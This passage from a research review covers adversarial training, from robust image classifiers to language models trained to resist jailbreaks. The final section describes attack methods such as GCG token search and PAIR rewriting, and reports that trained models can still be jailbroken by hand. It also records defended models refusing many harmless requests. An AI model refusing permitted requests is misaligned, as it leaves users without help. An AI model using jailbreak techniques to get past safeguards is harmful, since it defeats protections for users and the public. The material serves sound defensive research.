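Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the ceiling was a fault in the formula or a property of the test. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images, and the three people also classified the originals. Each gave an answer and rated their confidence as low or high.

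People did about 25% worse on the attacked versions of the images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people who classified it got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made, for example, a horse look like a dog.

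This is more than one would expect, given that Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far apart. A change of 8/255 can't turn one existing photograph into another, but it can apparently make a blurry 32-pixel horse look plausibly like a dog. Training attacks may do the same. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that became ambiguous after the ten-step training attack, and training on it would teach the network a dubious label.

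If people correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Invalid images therefore account for just over a quarter of the network's errors, and people can often classify the other 1,902 misclassified images correctly.

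The study is small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. Nobody tested people on the other 7,371 images. The attack was designed to fool the network, so 90.5% does not measure how people would do against attacks designed for them. A different network could also give a different human score, because the images came from one unusually robust network, and earlier work had found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. The close agreement with the scaling law is therefore encouraging but could be partly luck. The finding that some of the benchmark's images have wrong labels is better supported.

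### Vision transformers on CIFAR

The scaling law describes WideResNets, which had led the CIFAR leaderboards for years. Wu and colleagues trained vision transformers on the same 50 million EDM images as the 2023 network:

| Network | Passes over the data | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2, 85 million weights | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
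| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2, 302 million weights | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

One pass is 50,000 images, the size of the original training set. When both models are trained for the same number of passes, the large transformer scores 1.5 points higher than the WideResNet. Training the transformer five times as long adds another 2.8 points, so the longer training contributed more than the change of architecture.

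The longest run processed about as many samples as Bartoldson and colleagues' record run. It used a smaller network and far fewer distinct images, of slightly lower quality, yet scored 1.3 points higher under AutoAttack. Their formula would give only about 73% for a WideResNet of this size trained on the same number of images, so the ceiling could well depend on the architecture.

The transformers also needed a different optimiser, Lion. With the standard one, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.1% clean accuracy. Switching a WideResNet to Lion raised its AutoAttack accuracy by just 0.1 points, so the optimiser alone doesn't explain the transformers' lead.

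### A billion images from the web

Adversarial training on ImageNet had mostly used ImageNet's own 1.28 million training images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, went to more than a billion with a method called AdvXL, which does most of its training cheaply:

- In the first stage, the network sees a very large number of images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, with one attack step per image. A transformer splits a shrunken image into a quarter as many patches, so it needs about a quarter of the computation.
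- In the second stage, it sees far fewer images at 224 by 224 pixels, with three attack steps each.

Web images come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL uses CLIP's text encoder, with its weights fixed, to turn each caption into a vector. The image network is trained to map each attacked image to a vector that points towards its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions in the batch. The text vectors replace the class weights of an ordinary last layer. As in hypersphere embedding, the loss depends only on the angles between image and text vectors and on a learned scale.

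Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the recipe on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer:

| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Full-sized images in the first stage | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Full-sized images with 75% of patches hidden at random | 67.3% | 46.5% |
| Three attack steps in the first stage | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| One attack step in the second stage | 75.0% | 50.6% |
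| No second stage | 68.5% | 39.3% |

Shrinking the images lowered robustness by two points, much less than hiding patches did, probably because a small picture still shows the whole object. Extra attack steps in the first stage did not improve robustness. The second stage added 13 points, and spending the same computation on a longer first stage gave much worse results. Training on one-step attacks throughout did not collapse, which fits earlier evidence that catastrophic overfitting is less of a problem at 4/255 than at 8/255.

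The savings paid for larger experiments. ViT-L and ViT-H are progressively larger transformers, and ImageNet-21K is a wider collection of about 13 million labelled images. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are collections of captioned web images:

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | First-stage samples | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 73.4% | 53.0% | 1 |
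| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 75.0% | 55.0% | 3 |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 76.7% | 54.8% | 11 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% | 3 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% | 7 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% | 13 |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% | 18 |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% | 53 |

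When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-H is no more robust than ViT-L, although it takes more than three times the computation. With ImageNet-21K, ViT-H is 2.2 points more robust. A larger network therefore needs more varied data to justify the extra computation, much as Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues emphasise the variety of the data. In the one comparison that changes only the dataset, variety adds 1.1 points, and training longer on the same data then adds 2.2. The larger gains with web data come from comparisons that change several things at once, so it is hard to say how much variety contributed.

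Their largest network, ViT-g, has a billion weights. It reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, with 83.9% clean accuracy. The previous best had 59.6% and 78.9%, and ViT-g took about 15 times as much computation. Training at full size with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times more again. (The largest networks used two attack steps in the first stage, and finished with a short period on 336-pixel images.)

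ViT-g was trained only against L∞ attacks, but it also did better under the other norms. It kept 70.4% accuracy with an L2 budget of 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier L∞-trained network. With an L1 budget of 75, which limits the sum of the changes, it kept 46.7%, compared with 33.8%.

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 vision models trained on datasets of up to 22 billion images and found that ten times as much data lowered the success rate of black-box attacks by about 3.2% on average. Its attacks include random changes, masks and shifts in style, which are much weaker tests than AutoAttack. Even so, the results appear to follow the familiar pattern of diminishing returns.

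In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained on generated images for ImageNet instead of relying on images from the web, and reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. The loss oscillated during training and the network began to overfit to adversarial examples, so they introduced training strategies to reduce both problems. Their lead over AdvXL is half a point, which would be 27 images in AdvXL's 5,000-image test, but the result suggests that generated images can compete with a billion real ones on ImageNet as well.

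### The current records

The highest published accuracies under AutoAttack appear to date from 2025:

| Benchmark | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 74.97% | 95.76% | Wu and colleagues, vision transformers |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 86.06% | 97.00% | Wu and colleagues, vision transformers |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.07% | 82.45% | Wu and colleagues, vision transformers |
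| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 71.54% | – | Wu and colleagues, synthetic data |

This leaves out MeanSparse, which reported slightly higher figures on both CIFAR datasets. Croce and colleagues list the CIFAR-10 version on RobustBench at 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network it modifies. The list also includes results from outside attacks, so a stronger attack probably erased the gain. A second MeanSparse network on the list is also less robust than its original, at 68.94% compared with 71.07%.

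Leaderboards can also lag behind papers. The 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel compared in July 2026 reached at most 64%, well below AdvXL's 2024 result.

### Could the extra images give away the test set?

Half a billion CIFAR-like training images may include some very close to the 10,000 test images. This is less of a concern when the images come from a generator trained only on the original training images, because it has no access to the test images. It may copy some training images, but the network can be trained on those anyway. If it produces something close to a test image, it has learned what such images look like, which is the purpose of having more data. The result still applies only to images like CIFAR-10's, however many the generator makes.

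Real images carry more risk of overlapping with the test set. The Tiny Images collection contains the CIFAR-10 test set, so Carmon and colleagues excluded every image close to a test image. A web crawl of a billion images can also contain copies of ImageNet's test photographs, and any that aren't removed would raise both clean and robust accuracy.

Researchers can also leak information from the test set by using it to choose settings. Bartoldson and colleagues chose learning rates and batch sizes by robust accuracy on test images, and fitted their scaling law to losses on them. Wu and colleagues compared settings by test accuracy and set no training images aside for validation. Wang and colleagues did hold back 1,024 training images in 2023 to decide which version of the network to keep.

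Choosing among a few settings on 10,000 images probably adds at most a few tenths of a point. That matters when two records are half a point apart, but it is trivial next to the gap of nearly 18 points between the 2020 network trained on CIFAR-10 alone and the current record. Testing the leading networks on newly collected images would be a better check than testing them again on the old ones.

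## Do robust models withstand attacks they were not trained against?

Most of the robust accuracies so far are for attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. A real attacker could instead make larger changes, use a different norm, alter the picture in some other way (rotating it, pasting a patch on it, adding snow), or alter the object in front of the camera. Networks trained against L∞ attacks remain fairly robust when the allowed changes are somewhat larger. Their robustness to L2 attacks depends heavily on the architecture, and they often have almost none to L1 attacks. Their robustness to other kinds of change varies.

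### Larger budgets

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained a ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, at 4/255 and ran AutoAttack on it at several budgets:

| Budget | None | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 66.9% | 56.1% | 43.8% | 30.4% |

As attacks move just beyond the training budget, accuracy falls a little with each step rather than collapsing. Fine-tuning the same design at 8/255 for 25 passes over the data gave 33.2% accuracy at that budget, only about three points more than without this fine-tuning, and lowered clean accuracy to 71.7%.

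On CIFAR-10, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tried training at twice the usual budget. They tested the networks with GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack:

| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 15.8% |
| PGD training | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
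| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 10.1% |

PGD training at 16/255 raises accuracy under attack at that budget by 11 points but lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. TRADES gets worse on every measure, including robustness at the budget used in training.

Addepalli and colleagues blame perturbations that change an image's true class. In one example, a frog altered by 16/255 looks partly like a deer, but its training label is still "frog". Such mislabeling may explain the lost clean accuracy, but it doesn't explain why PGD training gained robustness at 16/255 while TRADES lost it.

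Their own method raises the budget gradually to 16/255. Up to 12/255, it trains much as usual. Above that, it alternates between two kinds of adversarial image:

- For the first kind, the attack pays a penalty for making the image look different, as measured by LPIPS, which compares the features that a network computes for two images. The network learns to give these images the same answer as the original.
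- For the second kind, the attack has no such penalty, so it may change the class. The training target is a blend of the network's outputs on the clean image and on a more heavily altered version. If the network classifies the heavily altered frog as a deer, the target might be 70% frog and 30% deer.

On a WideResNet-34-10, this method reached 58.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 26.6% at 16/255, compared with 56.2% and 23.1% for adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). The two methods had the same clean accuracy.

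The results at 16/255 are hard to interpret. AutoAttack counts an error even when the image really has come to look like another class, so 26.6% may be too harsh. Addepalli and colleagues prefer two black-box attacks that rarely change the class, which left 35.3%, but these attacks also miss some harmful changes. The budget at which the class changes depends on the image too. High-contrast pictures usually stay recognisable at budgets that spoil low-contrast ones. (Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid images even at 8/255.)

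### Other norms

The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The usual L1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, on the 0–1 scale, so an attacker could change 12 of an image's 3,072 values from 0 to 1. Each of those changes is about 32 times larger than an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. But the L∞ budget allows small changes to every value that add up to 96, so neither budget contains the other.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, found that training against L∞ attacks gave little robustness to L1 attacks. A ResNet-18 trained against L∞ attacks kept 48.1% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 59.7% under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, but only 6.3% under L1 attacks. On ImageNet, an L∞-trained ResNet-50 had 0.0% accuracy under L1 attacks with a budget of 255.

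Singh and colleagues found that a small part of the architecture can make a large difference. Vision transformers and ConvNeXts normally begin with a patch stem, which cuts the image into separate squares and turns each into a vector in one step. A convolutional stem does this gradually, with several small, overlapping filters. They trained networks with each stem against L∞ attacks only, then ran AutoAttack in all three norms:

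| Network | Stem | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S | Patch | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Patch | 54.3% | 48.5% | 23.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 54.4% | 50.1% | 24.8% |
| ViT-B | Patch | 50.0% | 52.1% | 33.1% |
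| ViT-B | Convolutional | 52.6% | 54.4% | 31.2% |

On the small ConvNeXt, the new stem raises robustness by less than a point under L∞ and by about ten points under each of the other norms. Singh and colleagues don't know why. The effect is much weaker on the large networks, where L2 robustness rises by about two points and the ViT-B loses some L1 robustness. This difference seems to come from size rather than training length. The large networks in the table were trained for only 50 passes and the small ones for 300, but the small networks already showed gaps of about ten points after 50.

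The choice between a transformer and an older convolutional network can matter even more. Singh and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S that another group had trained with the same number of passes and attack steps. Their L∞ accuracies were within about a point of each other, at 35.5% and 36.6%. Under L2 they scored 18.2% and 41.4%, and under L1 3.9% and 21.8%. (AdvXL's billion-weight transformer did far better than any of these under L2 and L1, also after L∞ training alone.)

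A gain in accuracy against L∞ attacks can come with a loss against other attacks. When Singh and colleagues trained the ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem using heavy data augmentation (strong random alterations of the training images), its L∞ accuracy rose by 4.9 points, but its L2 and L1 accuracies each fell by about four points.

### Training on several norms at once

The obvious remedy is to train against every norm. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proposed running all the attacks on each image and training on all the resulting examples, or only on the most damaging one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that this multiplies the computation by the number of attacks. Its method, MSD, runs a single attack that tries a step in each norm at every iteration and keeps the most damaging step.

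Croce and Hein compared these methods on a ResNet-18. The "all norms" column counts an image only if it survives the attacks in all three norms, and the times come from fine-tuning runs on the same architecture:

| Examples used in training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All norms | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 |
| All three attacks | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
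| Most damaging of the three | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| One random norm per batch | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| L1 or L∞ for each batch (E-AT) | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

Every method loses some robustness under L∞ but becomes much more robust under L1. Training on the most damaging example gives the best result across all norms but the lowest clean accuracy. *RAMP* (2024) attributes this low accuracy to worst-case examples being distributed differently from clean images.

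E-AT, Croce and Hein's method, does not train on L2 attacks. For a linear classifier, if no L1 or L∞ change within budget can alter the answer, then no weighted average of such changes can either. Those averages include every change of L2 length up to about 0.6, more than the usual budget of 0.5. Deep networks aren't linear, but E-AT's 66.4% accuracy under L2 attacks suggests that the argument roughly holds for them too.

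An existing robust network needs very little extra training to gain this broader robustness. Three passes of E-AT raised the accuracy of a large L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network across all three norms from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its L∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, a single pass raised a small transformer's accuracy across all three norms from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered both its clean and L∞ accuracy by about five points.

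### Patches, weather and distortion

Croce and Hein also tried attacks that no Lp norm describes well. The attacker might choose the contents of a small patch or a frame around the picture, the pattern of fog or snow, or a way of warping the image. They ran eight such attacks on WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10, including these six:

| Attack | Ordinary training | L∞ training | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
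| None | 94.4% | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| Patch | 8.1% | 21.6% | 37.7% |
| Frame | 2.6% | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 34.8% |
| Snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 33.4% |
| Warping | 0.2% | 59.4% | 58.6% |
| Changes to JPEG-compressed data | 0.0% | 5.1% | 38.7% |
| Worst of all eight attacks | 0.0% | 2.0% | 15.9% |

L∞ training helps a lot against warping and snow but hardly at all against the JPEG attack, and it makes the network less robust to fog. Training on several norms helps most against patches and the JPEG attack.

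*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, an ImageNet benchmark whose attacks developers are not supposed to train on. Its score compares a network's accuracy under each attack with the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. On a 100-class subset, L∞ training at 4/255 raised the average score from 14.0 to 42.3, but training at 32/255 reached only 31.8. The score against L∞ attacks kept rising up to a training budget of 16/255, so L∞ tests alone would have missed the decline. L2 training did better, with an average score of 50.7. Adding L∞ attacks to it doubled the computation and raised the score by 0.2 points.

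Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark in a 2023 revision of the same paper. Its eight main attacks run PGD on the settings of a visual effect, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, and the score is the average accuracy under them:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | L∞, 4/255 | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
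| ResNet-50 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | L∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-B | L∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L | Ordinary, with extra data | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | Self-supervised | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

On a ResNet-50, adversarial training clearly helps. But DINOv2, a large model that learned from unlabelled images without adversarial training, has the highest score. Part of its lead comes from its higher clean accuracy, since it keeps 32% of that accuracy under these attacks, while the adversarially trained ViT-B keeps 34% of its own. DINOv2 does much better than the ViT-B against an attack that overlays coloured polygons (46.2% vs. 8.1%) but worse against snow (14.2% vs. 27.1%).

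Combining data augmentation with adversarial training looks promising. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues added PixMix, which mixes training images with patterned pictures, to L∞ adversarial training at 4/255. The unforeseen-attack score rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and clean accuracy rose by two points.

### Rotations and physical objects

Rotating an image by a few degrees can change pixel values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255, so L∞ training gives no guarantee against it. Warping is the closest attack to rotation in these benchmarks. L∞ training brought accuracy under warping to 59.4% on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet ConvNeXt-B above reached only 23.8%.

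Attackers have also altered real objects, for example by putting patches on stop signs or wearing modified eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. ImageNet-UA leaves out such attacks because somebody has to make the object and each attack suits only certain kinds of image. The digital patch test gives a rough idea of the problem, since a sticker also changes a small area by a large amount. Accuracy on that test was 21.6% after L∞ training. This result can't replace a physical test, because a real sticker has to work from different angles and in different light, which makes the attack harder, and its maker may be able to use a larger area, which makes it easier.

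### Do data and size help without adversarial training?

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models and found that ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3.2 points lower. Almost none of the models had adversarial training, and the black-box attacks did not use gradients, so a model that does well on these tests may still fail completely under PGD.

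Much of that drop may come from model size. A model ten times as large had a success rate 13.4 points lower, and the larger models also tended to have more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points, while the effect of size was still 12.5 points.

They argue that data quality matters more than quantity. Attacks had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, against the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Models of similar size trained on about 155 times as many web images came close but did no better. This fits their explanation, but the models also differ in how they were trained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

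Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50s on images partly covered by coloured masks. The networks learned to handle masks of new shapes, sizes and orientations, but not new colours. The same limit appears when the attack's norm changes. Training covers variations of the attack it uses but may not cover other kinds of change.

### Do robust models see what people see?

If adversarial training taught networks to see as people do, they should be broadly robust. Some evidence suggests that it does, since images designed to change a robust network's answer often affect people's answers too. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) devised a harder test of this idea in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

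Researchers took four ImageNet networks trained at 4/255, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each pair of networks, they searched for pictures that one network confidently put in one class and the other in a different class, such as a lion and a race car. They searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, so that the pictures would contain recognisable forms instead of noise. The search produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

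On its own disputed pictures, each network agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

The two networks in a pair always disagree, so each person's choice matches exactly one of them, and the average across the four networks has to be about 50%, however well any one of them matches people. But none of the four stood out, even though a network that categorised these pictures as people do could have scored about 86%.

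A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no role in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The study detected no relationship between a network's robustness and its agreement with people, but with only 17 networks it could easily have missed a moderate one.

Reznik and colleagues chose pictures on which robust networks disagree, so these figures don't show how often such networks differ from people on ordinary photographs. They also didn't test ordinary networks, so their results don't show whether adversarial training brings networks closer to people. Earlier experiments on small images suggest that it does, because when a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one. Adversarial training may therefore make networks more like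 people, but still not very similar to them. L∞ training controls a network's answers only very close to real photographs, and the generated pictures lie far outside that region.

### Using a figure at 4/255

A network with 56% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 4/255 should do at least as well on similar photographs against smaller L∞ changes, and usually against black-box attacks within the same budget. This result guarantees very little about changes measured in other norms. An L2 change is certain to fall within the L∞ budget only if its length is at most 4/255, or about 0.016, which is less than a hundredth of the L2 budget of 2 that Singh and colleagues used.

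L∞ accuracy is also an unreliable way to choose between networks. After longer training, Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem beat the matching ViT-B under L∞ (56.1% to 54.7%) but lost under L2 (49.1% to 56.3%) and L1 (23.3% to 32.1%). A defender who expects other kinds of attack should test for them directly and check worst-case accuracy as well as the average. Croce and Hein's L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network averaged 30.5% across eight unusual attacks, but its accuracy would drop to 2.0% against an attacker who could choose the most effective of the eight for each image.

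## How is adversarial training done for language models?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but people can often get a harmful answer with a jailbreak, which rewords the request or adds text to it. As with images, adversarial training uses an attack to find inputs that make the model comply, and trains the model to refuse them. Searching for these inputs token by token is very slow, so most recent methods instead change the numbers that represent the text, which reduces the computation needed for training roughly tenfold. The resulting models resist many standard attacks, but they often refuse harmless requests too, and attackers who adapt to a defence can usually get past it.

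### What changes when the input is text

PGD works on images because a pixel value can change by a tiny amount. A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between two others. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, an attacker who adds ten tokens to a prompt has about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible sequences to choose from. The usual white-box attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to pick tokens that might help and then tests them by running the model.

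There is no obvious perturbation budget either, since two prompts can ask for the same thing and share almost no tokens.

The aim of training also changes, because making one harmful answer unlikely still leaves a language model countless other ways to phrase it. Training therefore pairs each harmful request with a harmful answer and a safe one. Because a model that refuses every request is perfectly robust but useless, training usually includes ordinary conversations too.

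### Training on searched prompts

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, which trains on prompts found with GCG. To save time, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and runs five GCG steps on only eight of them at each training step. GCG succeeded against the resulting 7-billion-parameter model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of the same size with ordinary safety training. The improvement was smaller against some other attacks, and *HarmBench* suggests that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

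Even with the pool, R2D2 requires a lot of computation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. One R2D2 update on a batch took 26 minutes on a single GPU, compared with 3.2 seconds for their own method.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Before a language model does anything else with a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a vector that represents it. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so PGD works on them. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, repeats these steps:

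1. Look up the embeddings of a harmful request.
2. Take ten gradient steps that change the embeddings to make a particular harmful answer more likely. The change to each embedding may be at most 5% to 10% as long as an average embedding, depending on the model.
3. Update the model so that, with these altered embeddings, the safe answer becomes more likely and the harmful one less likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model still answers normal requests.

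The loss has one term for each of these aims:

Loss = −log p(safe answer | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(normal answer | normal request)

Here x stands for the embeddings of the harmful request and δ for the perturbation. Suppose the model under attack gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.5 and the safe one 0.1. The first two terms are then 2.30 and −0.69, for a sum of 1.61. If training swaps the two probabilities, the sum falls to −1.61. The second term has no lower limit, so training could keep pushing the harmful answer's probability towards zero even if everything else got worse. Xhonneux and colleagues add cut-offs to both terms to prevent this.

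Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It measures h, the increase in the model's preference for the safe answer over the harmful one relative to a copy of the original model, on a logarithmic scale. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a setting. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, when the preference is about 7.4 times as strong as in the original. A larger h raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting into refusing everything.

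R2D2's training took 165.6 million forward and backward passes in total, compared with about 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. CAPO and CAT both made models more resistant to attacks made of real text, although the models had never trained on such attacks. After training with CAPO, a small model, Phi-3-Mini, withstood every attack in the main tests, which used only 40 harmful requests.

As a control, Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO without the perturbations and saw no gain in robustness, so the benefit comes from the attack, not the extra fine-tuning. One-step attacks worked about as well as ten-step ones but were slightly worse for usefulness. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the reported p-value implies that they compared only four models.

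### Why does it help against real prompts?

Most altered embeddings do not correspond to any text, and the perturbations are probably too small to turn one token into another. It is therefore surprising that training on these embeddings helps against jailbreaks.

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) study a much simpler system, a transformer with linear attention that is given numerical examples and predicts the value of a new input. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples, while the attacker alters the last few examples themselves. Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the model's error under this attack, and the limit falls as the training perturbations get larger.

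The limit also depends on the embedding matrix, which turns inputs into embeddings. If the matrix stretches some directions a lot, a small change to the input can become a large change inside the model. According to the theory, the matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches different directions, should be neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a term to CAT's loss that penalises variance in the singular values. On six real language models and six attacks, this gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness.

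The experiments offer some support for the theory, but it is still far from explaining jailbreaks. Predicting a number is very different from deciding whether to refuse, and lowering the limit on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error.

### Perturbing the inner layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbations at the model's inner layers. These layers are thought to represent more abstract features, so attacking them may reach the parts of the model responsible for harmful behaviour. Ordinary safety training seems mostly to suppress harmful abilities without removing them.

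Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb four layers spread evenly through the model, each with its own budget. The attack searches for changes that produce a harmful answer, and alters only the positions that belong to the prompt. They combined this with embedding attacks and tested it on Llama-3-8B:

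| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Most successful of six attacks | 48.8% | 14.3% | 6.8% |

The percentages are attack success rates, so lower is better. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The trained model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues managed to jailbreak the model by hand, but found it relatively hard.

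On Llama-2-7B, the combined method took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which take less compute than backward passes and are easy to run in large batches. Comparing the methods by number of passes therefore overstates the reduction in GPU hours.

### Combining real prompts with perturbations

*MixAT* (2025) describes a method of the same name that combines paraphrasing with embedding attacks. In about half of the training batches, it perturbs the embeddings of a paraphrase designed to make a harmful request more persuasive. In the other batches, it perturbs the embeddings of the plain request, as in CAT. The paraphrases cost less than a dollar for a whole training run, and they let the embedding attack reach regions it would not reach from the original wording.

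The results below are for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. Under "Any attack", a request counts as broken if at least one of seven tests succeeds, including making the request directly. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of 250 designed to detect models that refuse too much.

| Training | Paraphrase | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
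| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| LAT | 62.5% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% | $8 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

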